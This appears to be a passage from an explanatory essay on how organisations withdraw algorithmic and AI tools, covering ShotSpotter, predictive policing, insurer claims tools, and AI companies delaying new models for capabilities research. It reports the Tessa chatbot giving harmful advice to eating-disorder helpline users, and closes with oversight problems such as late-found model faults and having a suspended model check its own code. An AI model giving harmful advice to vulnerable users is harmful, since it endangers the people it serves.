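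### At once or in stages

In 2023 the Dutch police immediately stopped using another algorithm, which predicted whether individuals would become violent, after journalists at Follow the Money criticised it. According to Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, the police had never evaluated whether it was effective. Stopping immediately makes sense for a tool like that, which could seriously harm individuals and had no proven benefit.

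Denver's ShotSpotter contract expires at the end of 2026, and the police are removing the system in stages, starting in the areas with the fewest alerts, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). From 2020 to June 2026, the system produced 25,217 alerts, which led to 655 arrests, or about one for every 38 alerts. Officers found shell casings after 6,672 of the alerts. Starting where alerts are fewest limits the harm if the police have underestimated the tool, but it teaches them little about the areas with the most alerts. If they chose at random among similar neighbourhoods, they could compare those with and without sensors for a few months and learn much of what Chicago can't.

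Whether to remove a tool immediately or in stages depends on the errors it would make while still running. Suppose an insurer's tool wrongly rejects five more claims a week than its staff would. If the insurer removes the tool evenly over 12 weeks, the tool handles half the normal volume on average and wrongly rejects about 30 more claims than staff would. Stopping immediately would prevent those errors but might delay 400 other claims by a week. If the insurer can find and correct the 30 errors quickly, removing the tool in stages is probably better. If the tool is rejecting people who need money for urgent treatment, the insurer should stop using it immediately.

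When an organization stops using an AI tool too quickly, its backlog grows and staff invent their own methods. When a phased withdrawal is failing, the final date keeps moving and the users most attached to the tool have yet to give it up, as happened in parts of the Pentagon, where some staff slowed the removal of Claude.

### Work to take back and work to drop

When an organization stops using a tool, it can be left with work that nobody has planned for. Johnson and colleagues report that when courts ruled against algorithms that set people's care benefits, officials had to scramble to build a new process, for example by training human assessors. The Netherlands Court of Audit describes a milder case, in which the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, and its staff then had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible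 misuse.

The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. A chatbot is easy to switch off, but the staff who might have taken over Tessa's conversations were already gone.

Before the end date, someone should therefore review everything the tool produces and assign each item to a person or simpler software, or drop it. Chicago dropped the alerts and kept answering 911 calls. Dropping work frees time immediately and may reveal that nobody needed it. But someone may have needed it and not know it has gone, so the organisation can tell each output's recipients a month before it stops and check with them again a month after. If staff are working late to produce something by hand that no one remembers asking for, the review missed it.

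### Records and past decisions

Most of the algorithm owners that Johnson and colleagues studied didn't reconsider decisions already made using them. Companies didn't look again at rejected job applications, and Oregon didn't reopen closed child welfare investigations. After protests, however, British exam boards withdrew all the grades that an algorithm had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead.

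When an organisation stops using a tool because it made too many mistakes, some of those mistakes are still affecting people. Reopening every past decision is expensive and can upset people who had a fair result. An insurer could instead start by rechecking a random 200 of last year's rejections. If two were wrong, it might invite customers to appeal, but if 40 were wrong, it should probably review all the rejections. It can do either only if its logs show which decisions the tool influenced.

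To measure the change afterwards, the insurer also needs its own records from before it stopped using the tool, with the cases that involved the tool marked. Keeping these records takes storage and raises privacy questions, which the insurer can limit by setting a deletion date. The records should also include the reasons for the decision and what would justify bringing the tool back. When records are inadequate, both sides can go on for years citing the figures they prefer, as they have in Chicago.

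### Checking that the tool is gone

A tool can keep running after its contract ends. South Side Weekly reported that ShotSpotter sensors stayed active in several places where contracts had ended, and that some police departments still received alerts. Tools can also return under another name. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking later acquired some of its technology. A ban that names only a product may therefore not cover its successor.

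Outsiders can sometimes check whether an agency has stopped using a tool. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) describes searching transcripts of police radio for the word "ShotSpotter". Despite an occasional stray mention, cities with active contracts stood out from Chicago, Los Angeles and Saint Paul, which had none. The method works because officers say the name aloud. It wouldn't detect an analyst pasting reports into a chatbot on a private phone, which is similar to how one Pentagon official used Claude at home.

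After an office stops using an AI tool, it can look for continued use in network logs, expense claims and the list of connected accounts. Monitoring private devices is more intrusive and often illegal, and threats encourage people to hide their use. Asking staff which tasks have become hardest may reveal more, especially if they won't be punished for their answers. If a team said it needed the tool but works just as fast a month after losing it, either the tool contributed little or someone is still using an AI tool.

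### AI companies and their own models

The companies that make AI models also depend on them. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The employees argued that companies were close to fully automating that research, and that doing so would bring serious risks.

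On 30 November 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. This experiment is a real restriction, but it is much easier to accept than withdrawing a model that researchers already use. Nobody has yet built workflows on the new model or promised results that depend on it, and everyone can keep using the old one.

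If a new model would let researchers do 10% more work than they do now, they would lose about 1.4 days of work by waiting 14 days for it. If they worked at half their present speed without any model, they would lose seven days of work by going 14 days without their current one. These figures are invented, and the second loss would be much larger for researchers who can no longer do some tasks at all without a model.

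The wait is most useful if testers spend it looking for faults and someone has the authority to extend it when they find one. Some faults will appear later, perhaps on day 40, when the model is part of daily work. Anthropic could then return to the previous model if it had kept it ready, but that wouldn't help if both models had learned the same fault from the same training data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions tests in which one of the company's models could work for at least 16 hours. A sudden suspension might therefore also leave people with long, half-finished jobs they hadn't followed.

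Finding a decision-maker who isn't a user is hard in a company where nearly everyone uses the model and its sales pay their salaries. A board member or an outside safety body would be more independent, but would need to understand the evidence quickly. The company could rehearse stopping by taking the current model away from one research team for a day, without a replacement, and recording which work stops.

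The company would then have to check the code the faulty model had already written. If the model wrote 6,000 changes in a month and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, checking them takes 1,500 hours, or ten people working full time for a month. The company would normally give that job to the model it has just suspended. It could use an older model or a competitor's for a first pass, but it would still need someone who can read the code and tell whether that model was right.
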